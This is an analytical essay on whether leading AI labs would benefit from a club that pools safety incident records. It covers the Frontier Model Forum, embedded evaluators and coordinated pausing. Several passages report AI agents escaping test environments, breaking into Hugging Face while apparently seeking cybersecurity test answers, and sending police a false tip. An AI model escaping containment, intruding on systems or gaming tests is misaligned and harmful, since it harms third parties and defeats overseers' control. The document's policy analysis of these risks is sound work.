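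Suppose, with invented figures, that membership costs a lab a net $30 million a year while it leads and earns it a net $20 million a year while it follows. A lab that expected to lead a quarter of the time would gain an average of $7.5 million a year (¾ × 20 − ¼ × 30). It would break even if it expected to lead 40 per cent of the time, and lose money if it expected to lead more than that. When several labs keep overtaking one another, most of them can't expect to lead 40 per cent of the time.

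This works only if a lab has to join before it needs help. Otherwise it could stay out while it led and join once it lost the lead. A pool could discourage this by making new members wait for access, or by sharing only material submitted after they joined. But such rules would also keep useful warnings from a lagging lab that had just decided to take safety more seriously.

Another weakness of the insurance argument is that a lab can lose its lead in capability without losing its safety knowledge. When a rival releases a better model, the old leader keeps its staff, tests and incident records, and it probably still knows more about safety than most of the companies behind it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have published the most safety research in every year since 2023, even though the top place on Epoch AI's index changed so often in that time. A lab can also build capable models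 without knowing much about safety. xAI's models are strong enough that the Future of Life Institute included it among the leading developers, but the institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. If xAI took first place on a capability index next month, the other labs would have little reason to expect it to teach them much about subjects they have studied for years.

Other labs might have something to learn about the leading lab's newest model, though, since it could show hazards that weaker models don't. Each time the lead changes, a different lab could therefore have a few weeks of experience that the others lack. This would give the three labs that publish most more to teach each other than their similar research records suggest. The pool would also have to share that experience quickly. INPO's first notice about the leaking valves and its report on the Surry plant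 came about three months apart, and in that time the lead in AI would typically change almost twice.

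## Would one lab's accident hurt the others?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. OpenAI has borne most of the consequences. Its rivals have come under more scrutiny, but largely over their own incidents, and there is little sign that they lost or gained business because of the intrusion. An AI catastrophe, however, could hurt other labs more than a reactor accident hurts other utilities. A leading lab's interest in its rivals' safety therefore depends mainly on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is.

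### What the intrusion cost OpenAI

The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had reached five customer datasets and had apparently been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had seen models escaping from their test environment in late May and let the evaluation run. OpenAI therefore already had the warning it needed, much like the nuclear operators who failed to act on notices they had read.

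In September a Republican-led Senate subcommittee began investigating how OpenAI had handled the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). A public interest law group sued the company over the breach on 29 September, according to Walker's *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (2026). A day earlier, OpenAI had said it would halt the release of its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done poorly in safety tests. It had also paused some of its training. These delays gave competitors time, but OpenAI shelved the release because of the model's test results, and the breach contributed only indirectly, if at all.

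On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and no other lab. He alleges that OpenAI told his investigators about more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business arm. If a court treated 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be only $400,000, though it could count violations differently. Bonta also wants a court order making OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, which would matter much more.

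OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, objected that the suit singles out his company over a challenge that every major lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If he is right, California has gone after one lab for a fault they all share. After Three Mile Island, by contrast, regulators delayed reactors that belonged to companies with no part in the accident. (At least eight states are also suing OpenAI, but over harm they say its chatbot did to children and other users.)

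California's suit against OpenAI gives labs a reason to be careful about what they put in writing. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta's office accuses OpenAI of refusing to describe all the incidents it knew about. A pool of incident records would be meant to collect cases like the fifty or so that went undisclosed, but OpenAI's lawyers might worry that a report to other labs could be used as evidence in court.

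### Which consequences reached other labs?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Walker reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI's disclosure, so it may not be a case of one lab's accident bringing investigators to all of them. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* cites a person with knowledge of the inquiry who said the FTC had taken early steps by the time of the disclosure. The FTC says it opened the inquiry "this summer", according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026).

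These accounts are compatible if the FTC began in June or early July, or if it made informal enquiries first and opened a formal investigation later. The intrusion happened shortly before OpenAI announced it, so the accounts leave a gap of a few days. Still, the intrusion probably did not start the inquiry, though it may well have sped it up.

In mid-October the FTC demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, as *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) first reported. On 26 October, the same day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) adds that people at other AI companies had received such demands too, but the FTC would not say where they worked. Anthropic warned in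 its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and force it to change its models.

Anthropic has clearly been hurt, but it isn't clear that OpenAI's accident is the cause. Anthropic's own models had breached three organisations during security tests. In October they tried to get into government sites, and one sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a homicide, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. By late October OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies known to have received FTC demands for documents, and both had had incidents of their own. An investigation of a lab with a clean record would be much better evidence that one lab's accident hurts the others.

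One lab's accident can also expose faults at others. After OpenAI's disclosure, other AI firms, including Anthropic, made similar ones. Some may have checked their records because of what happened at OpenAI, or may have decided that customers and officials would soon ask. Such exposure hurts a rival only if the rival has the same problem, so it gives a lab good reason to fix its own systems but little reason to fix anyone else's.

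The White House accord of 29 September did cover the industry. Leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised President Trump they would adopt safety systems against major risks such as cyberattacks and the creation of chemical weapons. They also agreed to call AI "superintelligence", the term he prefers. The pledge is voluntary, and Walker describes its rules as similar to what the companies were already doing, so they probably had to change very little. It followed a summer of incidents at several labs, so it can't be attributed to the intrusion alone.

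No binding rule that cites the intrusion appears to have passed by mid-November. OpenAI endorsed a Massachusetts bill on frontier AI safety the day it disclosed the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Anthropic had endorsed a more demanding version weeks before, so the bill was not a response to the accident. Constantin reports that existing European rules may not cover the model that OpenAI blamed.

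Companies that release their models' weights arguably had the most to fear from new rules. OpenAI's closed models had carried out the attack, but safety advocates worried about what would happen when open models, which people can download and strip of their safeguards, became as capable. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, puts open models three to six months behind closed ones. Within days of the disclosure, Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and others signed an open letter urging the American government not to ban open models. Nvidia then led dozens of companies in forming an alliance to build open-source tools for cyber defence.

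A ban would have hurt the developers of open models but might have helped OpenAI and Anthropic by sending them those developers' customers. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has accused AI firms of frightening the public to get rules that would keep smaller competitors from catching up. OpenAI's behaviour here doesn't fit that charge very well, because it signed the letter against a ban. Google also signed, but Anthropic didn't. Still, if an accident leads to rules that a leading lab can meet and its rivals can't, the leader has less to fear from the accident and may even benefit.

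### Did customers or investors react?

Revenue figures don't show that OpenAI's customers moved to Anthropic, its closest competitor. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, which began ten days before the intrusion. That was 45 per cent more than in the second quarter, but the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the quarter weak by Anthropic's standards and says the company struggled relative to OpenAI. He blames customers' dislike of several Anthropic releases, one model's problems with data retention, and how impressive OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was.

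On this account, the lab that had the accident gained ground on a lab that might have profited from it. But the figures are too coarse to rule out that some business moved the other way. Anthropic's revenue grew by about $5.2 billion in one quarter. An extra $500 million of business because of the intrusion would have been about a tenth of that increase, and nobody could have detected it. Customers who wanted a safer supplier may also have had trouble finding one, since Anthropic disclosed its own breaches nine days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

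Anthropic's expected valuation also gives no sign that investors had turned against the industry. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports an expected value of more than $1 trillion, and The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* gives estimates of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. Neither figure shows what the company would have been worth without the summer's accidents.

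After Three Mile Island, researchers studied how the accident affected other companies' share prices. There appears to be no similar study of AI companies. One obstacle is that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares in July. Researchers could look at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but these companies earn most of their money from other businesses. Google and Amazon also compete with Anthropic and own part of it, so an accident there might bring them customers while reducing the value of their stakes. Even after Anthropic lists its shares, researchers will need months of ordinary trading before they can tell an unusual price movement from a normal one.

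### How the labs differ from the utilities

AI customers can change supplier much more easily than the utilities' customers could. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe says that labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't have "huge moats" despite their many users, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. A September report by Mozilla put the best open-weight models only about four months behind the best closed American ones. Two companies account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, so losing even one customer can matter a great deal. A lab could therefore win business after a rival's accident, which a neighbouring utility could not.

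Governments also find it harder to stop the AI industry than the nuclear one. The NRC could hold up new reactors by withholding their licences, but no American agency licenses AI labs. The FTC and state attorneys general can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and courts can order a company to change its practices, but each company requires a separate case. Models that people have already downloaded would keep running whatever a court ordered. If a government did halt AI development, the labs with the largest data centres would be the easiest to stop, so the leading labs might lose the most.

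The Trump administration has largely left AI companies alone, on the grounds that America has to win a race with China, and in September Trump wrote that he would "only encourage AI". The public is more worried. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* describes a poll in which 64 per cent of American adults said that AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Similar fears led to tighter rules for the utilities. The federal government is blocking such rules for AI, though another president or a bad enough accident could change its policy. A government that wants to win a race also has a good reason to punish the lab at fault and let the others carry on.

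The worst possible accident is much larger in AI than in nuclear power. The Price-Anderson scheme covers about $15 billion in damages before Congress has to step in. Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Bill Gates has said that AI is powerful enough to "drive events that cause a billion deaths" (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Neither statement is a measurement, and a company lists risks in a share offering partly to protect itself from lawsuits. But a utility could expect to still have customers, staff and a functioning country after the worst accident at someone else's reactor, while a lab could not be sure of any of these after the worst AI accident.

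### Why a catastrophe would bind the labs tightly

No lab has worked out how to make a capable model reliably do what its developers intend. If one lab's agents caused a disaster, its rivals would find it hard to explain why their own agents couldn't do the same, particularly after so many had disclosed smaller failures. After Chernobyl, American utilities could at least point out that their reactors had a different design.

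An AI accident can also damage other companies directly. The meltdown at Three Mile Island did not damage Duke's reactors, but OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, within days of escaping. Hugging Face did not compete with OpenAI to build frontier models, but a future accident might reach a lab that does, or damage the cloud services that several labs use.

The labs' debts and contracts also expose them to each other's accidents. Anthropic has agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and it can't cancel most of these deals. Spread evenly, the payments would be $45 billion to $64 billion a year. Like the utilities with finished but unlicensed reactors, Anthropic would have to keep paying even if a government halted its sales after an accident at another lab. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at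 the end of June, enough to cover those payments for two or three years if it had no other costs.

A collapse at Anthropic would also hurt its rivals. Of the $450 billion, $111 billion is for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $31 billion for Microsoft, all of which have models that compete with Anthropic's. Labs also depend on the same investors. The New Republic reports that AI stocks accounted for nearly three-quarters of the S&P 500's gains in 2026, and suggests that even a disappointing share sale by Anthropic could shake confidence in AI generally. A disaster could do much more damage and leave every lab short of money at once.

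Anthropic has acknowledged some of this dependence. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company warned in its S-1 that the rest of the industry might not adopt similar safety measures, leaving risks that its own precautions could not fully prevent. Bill Lee had made the same point about utilities.

Market prices are unlikely to reflect the most extreme shared risk, that an accident at one lab kills everyone. As thezvi observes, Anthropic's shares and bonds would be worth the same if AI killed everyone. An investor who thinks extinction is likely can't make money by selling the shares, so share prices could remain high even if investors were very worried. A study that found no market reaction to a rival's accident would show only that investors did not expect ordinary financial losses.

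### Why smaller accidents might help a rival

Other labs can benefit commercially from an accident that isn't bad enough to discredit AI as a whole, because they can keep their own customers and win some from the lab at fault. A company that has lost confidence in one lab's agents will probably still want agents, and it can buy them from another lab. Investigators and courts also take up the time of the lab at fault, and if that lab delays its next model, its rivals face a weaker competitor for a few months.

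Accidents may also shock people less when they happen often. Axios reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of potential security incidents. If failures are that common, one more at another lab is unlikely to turn customers against the whole industry. Three Mile Island frightened people partly because nothing like it had happened at an American power plant before.

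OpenAI's experience only weakly supports this argument. The state lawsuits and the Senate inquiry targeted only OpenAI, as the argument implies, but the customers who were expected to leave do not seem to have left in large numbers. A rival might reasonably conclude that a moderate accident at another lab will neither hurt nor help it much.

To see how the two kinds of accident combine, suppose that a leader's rivals have one moderate accident a year between them, which brings the leader $200 million of business. Suppose also that a catastrophe at any of them would wipe out the leader's entire value of $1.5 trillion, the low end of the estimates for Anthropic. If *p* is the yearly chance of such a catastrophe and joining a pool would halve both risks, then:

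yearly value of safer rivals = ½ × (*p* × $1.5 trillion − $200 million)

If the annual chance were 1 in 1,000, safer rivals would be worth $650 million a year to the leader, before subtracting what it lost by sharing its methods. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, safer rivals would cost the leader about $92 million a year. The leader would break even at about 1 in 7,500. Nobody can measure a probability that small from experience, so two leaders with the same accident records could reach opposite conclusions about whether to help.

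The formula counts only the value of the company, but the people who run a lab have more to lose. Anthropic's founders hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters. They could decide to spend more on their rivals' safety than the share price would justify, because they and their families would be among the victims of the worst accidents. Dario Amodei, a founder and the chief executive, has said that badly managed AI could be a risk to all of humanity.

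A leading lab that feared catastrophes but expected to profit from rivals' smaller accidents would want labs to share warnings about only the most dangerous failures and deal with the rest on their own. But it is hard to tell the two apart in time. In late May, OpenAI's models were only getting out of a test environment, and OpenAI let the test continue. By July, agents had got out and attacked another company. If labs had shared only the failures that already looked catastrophic, they might have withheld the warning from May.

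## What else could a club offer the leading labs?

The leading AI labs already belong to a club, the Frontier Model Forum, which counts against the argument that they have little reason to join one. But membership seems to require very little of them. To get the leaders to do more for weaker developers, a club would probably have to offer them something besides knowledge. Protection against copying and legal cover for cooperation are both plausible. A leader may gain even more from reliable evidence that its rivals are also taking care, because it can't get that evidence on its own.

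### The club the leaders already have

In June 2026 the Forum had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its executive director listed them in a statement to a congressional subcommittee, *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026). The same six were members when Felstead wrote about the Forum in 2025.

All of them have signed an agreement on sharing information, which the Forum made public in March 2025 in Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers three categories:

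- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or ways of corrupting a model's training data;
- threats, meaning attempts to manipulate a model or get into it without permission, and the people behind them;
- capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help make biological weapons, attack computer systems or act without human direction.

Only members receive the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine purposes for which they may use it, all related to safety or security. For example, a member may use a rival's list of jailbreaks to strengthen its own filters, but not to make its chatbot more attractive. If members obey that rule, they lose less business by sharing.

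In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose in biology or computer security. In May, it said the sharing had led to concrete improvements at member firms.

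The Frontier Model Forum hasn't published how many reports its members have shared, who contributed them, or any example of an improvement. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic supplied a hundred valuable warnings or each firm shared a few things it was about to publish anyway. Nobody outside the Forum appears to know whether OpenAI told the other members in May 2026 that its models were escaping from their test environment. The Forum recommended that same month that companies use voluntary channels to report near misses of this kind.

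The Forum's existence is weak evidence that leaders want to pool what they know. Sharing is voluntary, and the published descriptions of the agreement mention no minimum contribution, inspections or penalty for withholding information. A firm can belong with few obligations and share only what suits it. The members are also large, well-funded companies, so the leaders among them are not being asked to share knowledge with small developers. In February the Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier companies, and in May it was still working on that.

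### Three tests for a benefit

A benefit is most likely to draw a leader into a club if it meets three conditions. The club must be able to withhold it from outsiders, or the leader can get it without joining. The leader should value it at least as much as a laggard does, or the club will attract mainly laggards. And the leader must need other firms to get it.

The second test is not strictly necessary, because the participation condition does not depend on other firms' gains. But a benefit that fails the test does nothing to correct the imbalance that pooled knowledge creates. In this table, "yes" means that a benefit passes. The verdicts are judgements, which the rest of the section explains.

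| Possible benefit | Can the club exclude outsiders? | Does a leader value it at least as much as a laggard? | Does a leader need others to get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence against copying | Mostly | Yes | Partly |
| Legal cover for cooperation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Threat intelligence from government | Yes | Probably not | Mostly no |
| Shared insurance | Yes | Only for very large losses | Only for very large losses |
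| A reputation for care | Yes, if entry is strict | No | No |
| Assurance about rivals | Only partly | Yes | Yes |

### Defence against copying

A developer can copy much of a model's ability without seeing its weights, by sending it many prompts, collecting the answers and training its own model on them. This is called distillation, and many companies use it legitimately, for instance to make a smaller version of their own model. Meserole calls it adversarial when someone does it on an industrial scale and against the provider's terms of service. The copy gains the original's capabilities without its safeguards.

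The leading labs clearly care about their models being copied. Google and OpenAI published complaints about it on 12 February 2026, and Anthropic did the same eleven days later. They also have more to lose than other labs, because a copier wants answers from the best model it can reach. A lab that is behind has little worth copying and may be copying others itself.

A lab can block suspicious accounts on its own service, but it sees only part of what a copier does. Suppose a copier wants three million answers. It could open 1,000 accounts at each of three labs and take 1,000 answers through each account, so each would look like an ordinary busy customer's. If one lab worked out that its 1,000 accounts belonged together, sharing their payment details or network addresses might help the other two labs find the rest. Without a warning, a copier banned by one lab can move to the next. The club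 can keep such warnings from outsiders, although a non-member would still benefit if the copier gave up.

Forum members may use shared information only for safety and security, but a lab also has a commercial reason to stop others from copying its models, and it isn't obvious that protecting a company's lead qualifies. Meserole told Congress that copying is a safety concern because when a copier releases its model openly, anyone can misuse it without safeguards to stop them. He also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

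Joint defence against copying could in principle compensate leading labs for teaching others. If sharing its safety methods with weaker firms cost a leader $100 million a year and protection from copying saved it $150 million, it would accept the two as a package. But it would rather have the protection without the teaching, and a few leading labs can arrange that among themselves. The package would work only if somebody could stop them from doing so.

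### Legal cover for cooperation

Competition law could provide that leverage, because the leaders can't change it themselves. Felstead identifies four ways cooperation between labs might break American antitrust law: restricting output, fixing prices, dividing up the market or exchanging commercially sensitive information. Uncertainty about the law may be enough to deter labs from cooperating.

From 2000 to 2024, the Department of Justice and the FTC had joint guidelines which accepted that competitors sometimes need to work together and that consumers may benefit. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators to explain what safety coordination existing law allows. To address the uncertainty, Felstead suggests that Congress adapt its existing special rules for information sharing and joint research, or that the agencies issue new guidance.

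Legal cover is most useful to labs that want to slow down together. An agreement to stop training new models reduces what customers can buy, and an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls a coordinated pause the sharpest form of the antitrust problem. Labs need legal cover less for sharing safety knowledge. Exchanging a list of jailbreaks leaves customers with the same choice of products, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without any new law.

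A club can supply some antitrust protection, such as a standard contract, a lawyer at meetings and a record of what the firms discussed. The Forum says that its arrangements ensure compliance with antitrust law, but only courts and competition authorities can decide whether they do. Immunity would have to come from Congress, which might grant it only to a club that admitted smaller developers on fair terms or passed urgent warnings to them. The leaders would then have to help laggards to get the immunity they want.

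### Intelligence, insurance and reputation

According to Meserole, groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used AI agents in cyber operations, from scouting a target to removing its data. Labs know what attackers typed into their models, while governments have other information about those attackers that no lab has. Combining this knowledge would help everyone defending against such groups.

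But the leaders don't need a club for this. Meserole told Congress that many frontier developers already have their own voluntary channels to the American government, including one to its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels before building new ones. An agency that learned of a plot to steal OpenAI's weights would presumably warn OpenAI directly. A small developer with no contacts in Washington would gain more from a club that passed such warnings on. Only governments can grant two other rewards, deference from regulators and preference in public procurement.

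Insurance has a similar weakness. Suppose six labs form a mutual fund to share their losses equally, and each has a 1 in 50 chance a year of causing an accident that costs it $20 billion. Alone, a lab would have to pay the full $20 billion. In the fund, it would pay one-sixth, or about $3.3 billion, whenever any of the six had an accident. That could save a small developer from bankruptcy, but Anthropic could pay the $20 billion out of its cash and short-term investments.

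An equal split would also be unfair to a careful lab. If one of the six halved its risk to 1 in 100, its expected loss outside the fund would be $200 million a year. Its expected payments to the fund would be about $367 million a year, because it would be helping to cover five riskier labs. To keep such a member, the fund would have to charge each lab according to its risk, which means inspecting them all.

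The fund would appeal more to a leading lab if it covered losses too large for any one company. But an accident that cost $500 billion might well damage every lab's business at once, so members would owe the largest payments when they could least afford them. A fund like this works best when its members' losses are independent. It would still give each member a financial reason to make the others safer, as do the premiums that reactor owners owe after a nuclear accident.

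A reputation for care is one of the benefits least likely to attract a leading lab. Customers could treat membership as a sign that a lab is careful only if careless labs couldn't get in. Membership of the Forum isn't currently a reliable sign of care. OpenAI and Anthropic both belonged to it when their models broke into other organisations. Anthropic and Meta are both members, though the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic twice Meta's score for safety practices. A customer who knew only that a lab was a member would have to assume its safety practices were somewhere between theirs, which helps Meta and harms Anthropic.

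The best lab would therefore do better with evidence about itself alone. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to them, because some of it would help attackers or is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show the material to outsiders, who then publish their conclusions. These are meant for the public, but rivals can read them too.

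### Why a leader might want restraint more than knowledge

A lab's lead typically lasts about seven weeks, so four extra weeks of testing would use up more than half of it. If every rival also spent four extra weeks on testing, the leading lab would stay ahead.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, described this as a collective action problem. AI companies may all prefer a world in which everyone develops AI responsibly, yet each may cut corners for fear that the others will. Their analysis assumes that companies care only about profit, though they say real ones care about other things too.

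What a lab gains by rushing while its rival is careful determines whether better information can solve the problem. Suppose two labs each choose between taking care and rushing. The table gives the value of each outcome to one of them, using invented figures that include the lab's expected losses from accidents.

| | Rival takes care | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab takes care** | 10 | 2 |
| **Lab rushes** | 8 | 5 |

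Here the lab does best when both take care, but being careful alone is the worst outcome. Its choice depends on *q*, the probability it gives to the rival's taking care. Care is the better choice if:

10*q* + 2(1 − *q*) > 8*q* + 5(1 − *q*)

This is true whenever *q* is above 0.6. A lab that thought its rival had an even chance of taking care would rush, and could expect 6.5. If an inspector it trusted raised that estimate to 0.8, the lab would take care and expect 8.4, a gain of 1.9 without learning how to fix anything. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side will cooperate once it is confident enough that the other will.

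Now suppose that rushing while its rival was careful would win a lab enough extra business to make the outcome worth 12 instead of 8. Rushing would then be better whatever the rival did, so the labs would face a prisoner's dilemma. Knowing that the rival is careful no longer helps, because it only makes cheating more tempting. Inspection can still work, even if it misses some cheating, provided the rival responds to what the inspector finds. If an inspector catches a cheating lab early with probability *d*, and the other lab then rushes too, the cheating lab can expect 12 − 7*d*. This is less than the 10 it would get from being careful once *d* is above about 29 per cent.

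Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to a number in this example. High trust means a high *q*. The others are a large shared gain when both cooperate (the 10), a small loss for a lab that is careful alone (the 2), a small gain from exploiting a careful rival (the 8 or 12) and a large shared loss when both rush (the 5, which should be lower). Fast, reliable inspection raises trust and shortens the time for which a careful lab is exposed and a cheating lab is ahead.

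Nobody can say for certain whether the labs face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Axios put the first, gloomier possibility in its headline, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), but some of what the labs have said fits an assurance game better. After the attack on Hugging Face, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the industry might have to pace its development to give society time to adapt. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. According to Lawfare, one lab has indicated that it would halt work on its most lucrative products if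 its competitors verifiably did the same.

Such statements are easy to make, and a company may offer to stop partly because it expects the others to refuse. The offer's condition is still informative because it requires proof about competitors, which neither incident records nor remedies would supply.

Assurance would be worth less to a lab with a long lead, or in a market where arriving first brought little advantage. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that latecomers sometimes do better because they can learn from the first firm's research and mistakes. They also cite work on perpetual research races, where the further ahead the front-runner is, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed. The lead in AI changes hands so often that the present leaders can't count on a long lead.

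### What the embedded evaluators can check

Since September, two leading labs have begun to let outsiders in. Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

An evaluator needs to work inside a lab to tell whether it is taking care. Outside testers have usually seen a model only shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier. Some of the worst dangers come from models used only within the company. Others depend on whether staff monitor every system and how they respond to warnings, which nobody can learn by questioning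 the finished model.

Of the two labs, Anthropic has gone further. In October it gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have roughly the same access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, but METR may challenge them in public.

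Those terms seem to have been hard won. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted considerable control over what evaluators published because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is examining one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. Apollo Research has sent six people for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for faults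 such as deception. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

This is less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something.

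OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. But employees may be reluctant to talk. OpenAI fired three of them in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of the three told CNBC (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026) or wrote publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes that. If staff are afraid to talk, a rival should put less trust in a clean report.

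A rival that believed Altman's promise in September would have overestimated how much it would learn about OpenAI. The programme fell short of the promise, which is a good argument for a club that sets minimum terms. When each lab negotiates its own terms, the public reports will be hard to compare, and a lab that has opened up can't insist that the others do too.

A club could also decide which evaluators count as independent. Anthropic's first named evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter against significant commercial ties of that kind. If members paid into a common fund and the club chose the evaluators, no lab could reward a friendly evaluator with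 more work.

### From safety checks to a common pace

The evaluators' announced work covers how models behave and how well the labs monitor them. None of it is designed to show whether a lab is moving more slowly than it could. A leading lab that fears being overtaken would also want to know whether its rivals had finished their tests before starting the next training run, and whether they had stopped when a model failed one.

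*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes four ways to arrange for developers to pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. In the first, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under pressure from the public. In the second, developers agree in advance to pause together. In the third, one auditor tests the models of several developers, who all pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires the tests and the pause.

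The third version would suit a club, and METR could be a candidate for auditor. It is already working with Anthropic and OpenAI. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it also assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which gave it access to their most capable internal models. A single auditor could apply one standard to every lab. It could report only that a lab had completed the agreed tests before going on, without telling rival members how that lab's model works.

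A leader would give up much less through such a report than by pooling its knowledge, because the details would go to the auditor and not to competitors. Assurance can therefore keep members in a club even if they teach one another nothing, which is good for the club but not necessarily for the laggards.

The rule that everyone pauses when one model fails would change that. Suppose each week of a pause cost the leader $100 million, and a laggard's model had failed a test that the leader knew how to pass. If explaining the fix would shorten the pause by three weeks, the leader would save $300 million. The agreement would make safety a weakest-link good by contract. Unfortunately, it would also give the leader a reason to keep weak developers out of the club.

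If a club excludes them, it can't stop them from benefiting when its members slow down. The best open-weight models are only about four months behind, so leaders who paused for six months while nobody else did would probably lose their lead. A short delay for testing carries much less risk. This is why assurance passes only part of the first test, and why critics of "Pacing the Frontier" called its signatories naive about China, as The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports.

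### Could the club become a cartel?

The same critics warned of regulatory capture, in which the labs would use safety rules to protect themselves from competition. This charge deserves a serious answer because the largest companies in an industry do much of what a cartel does if they meet in private, agree to delay new products and decide which firms may join them.

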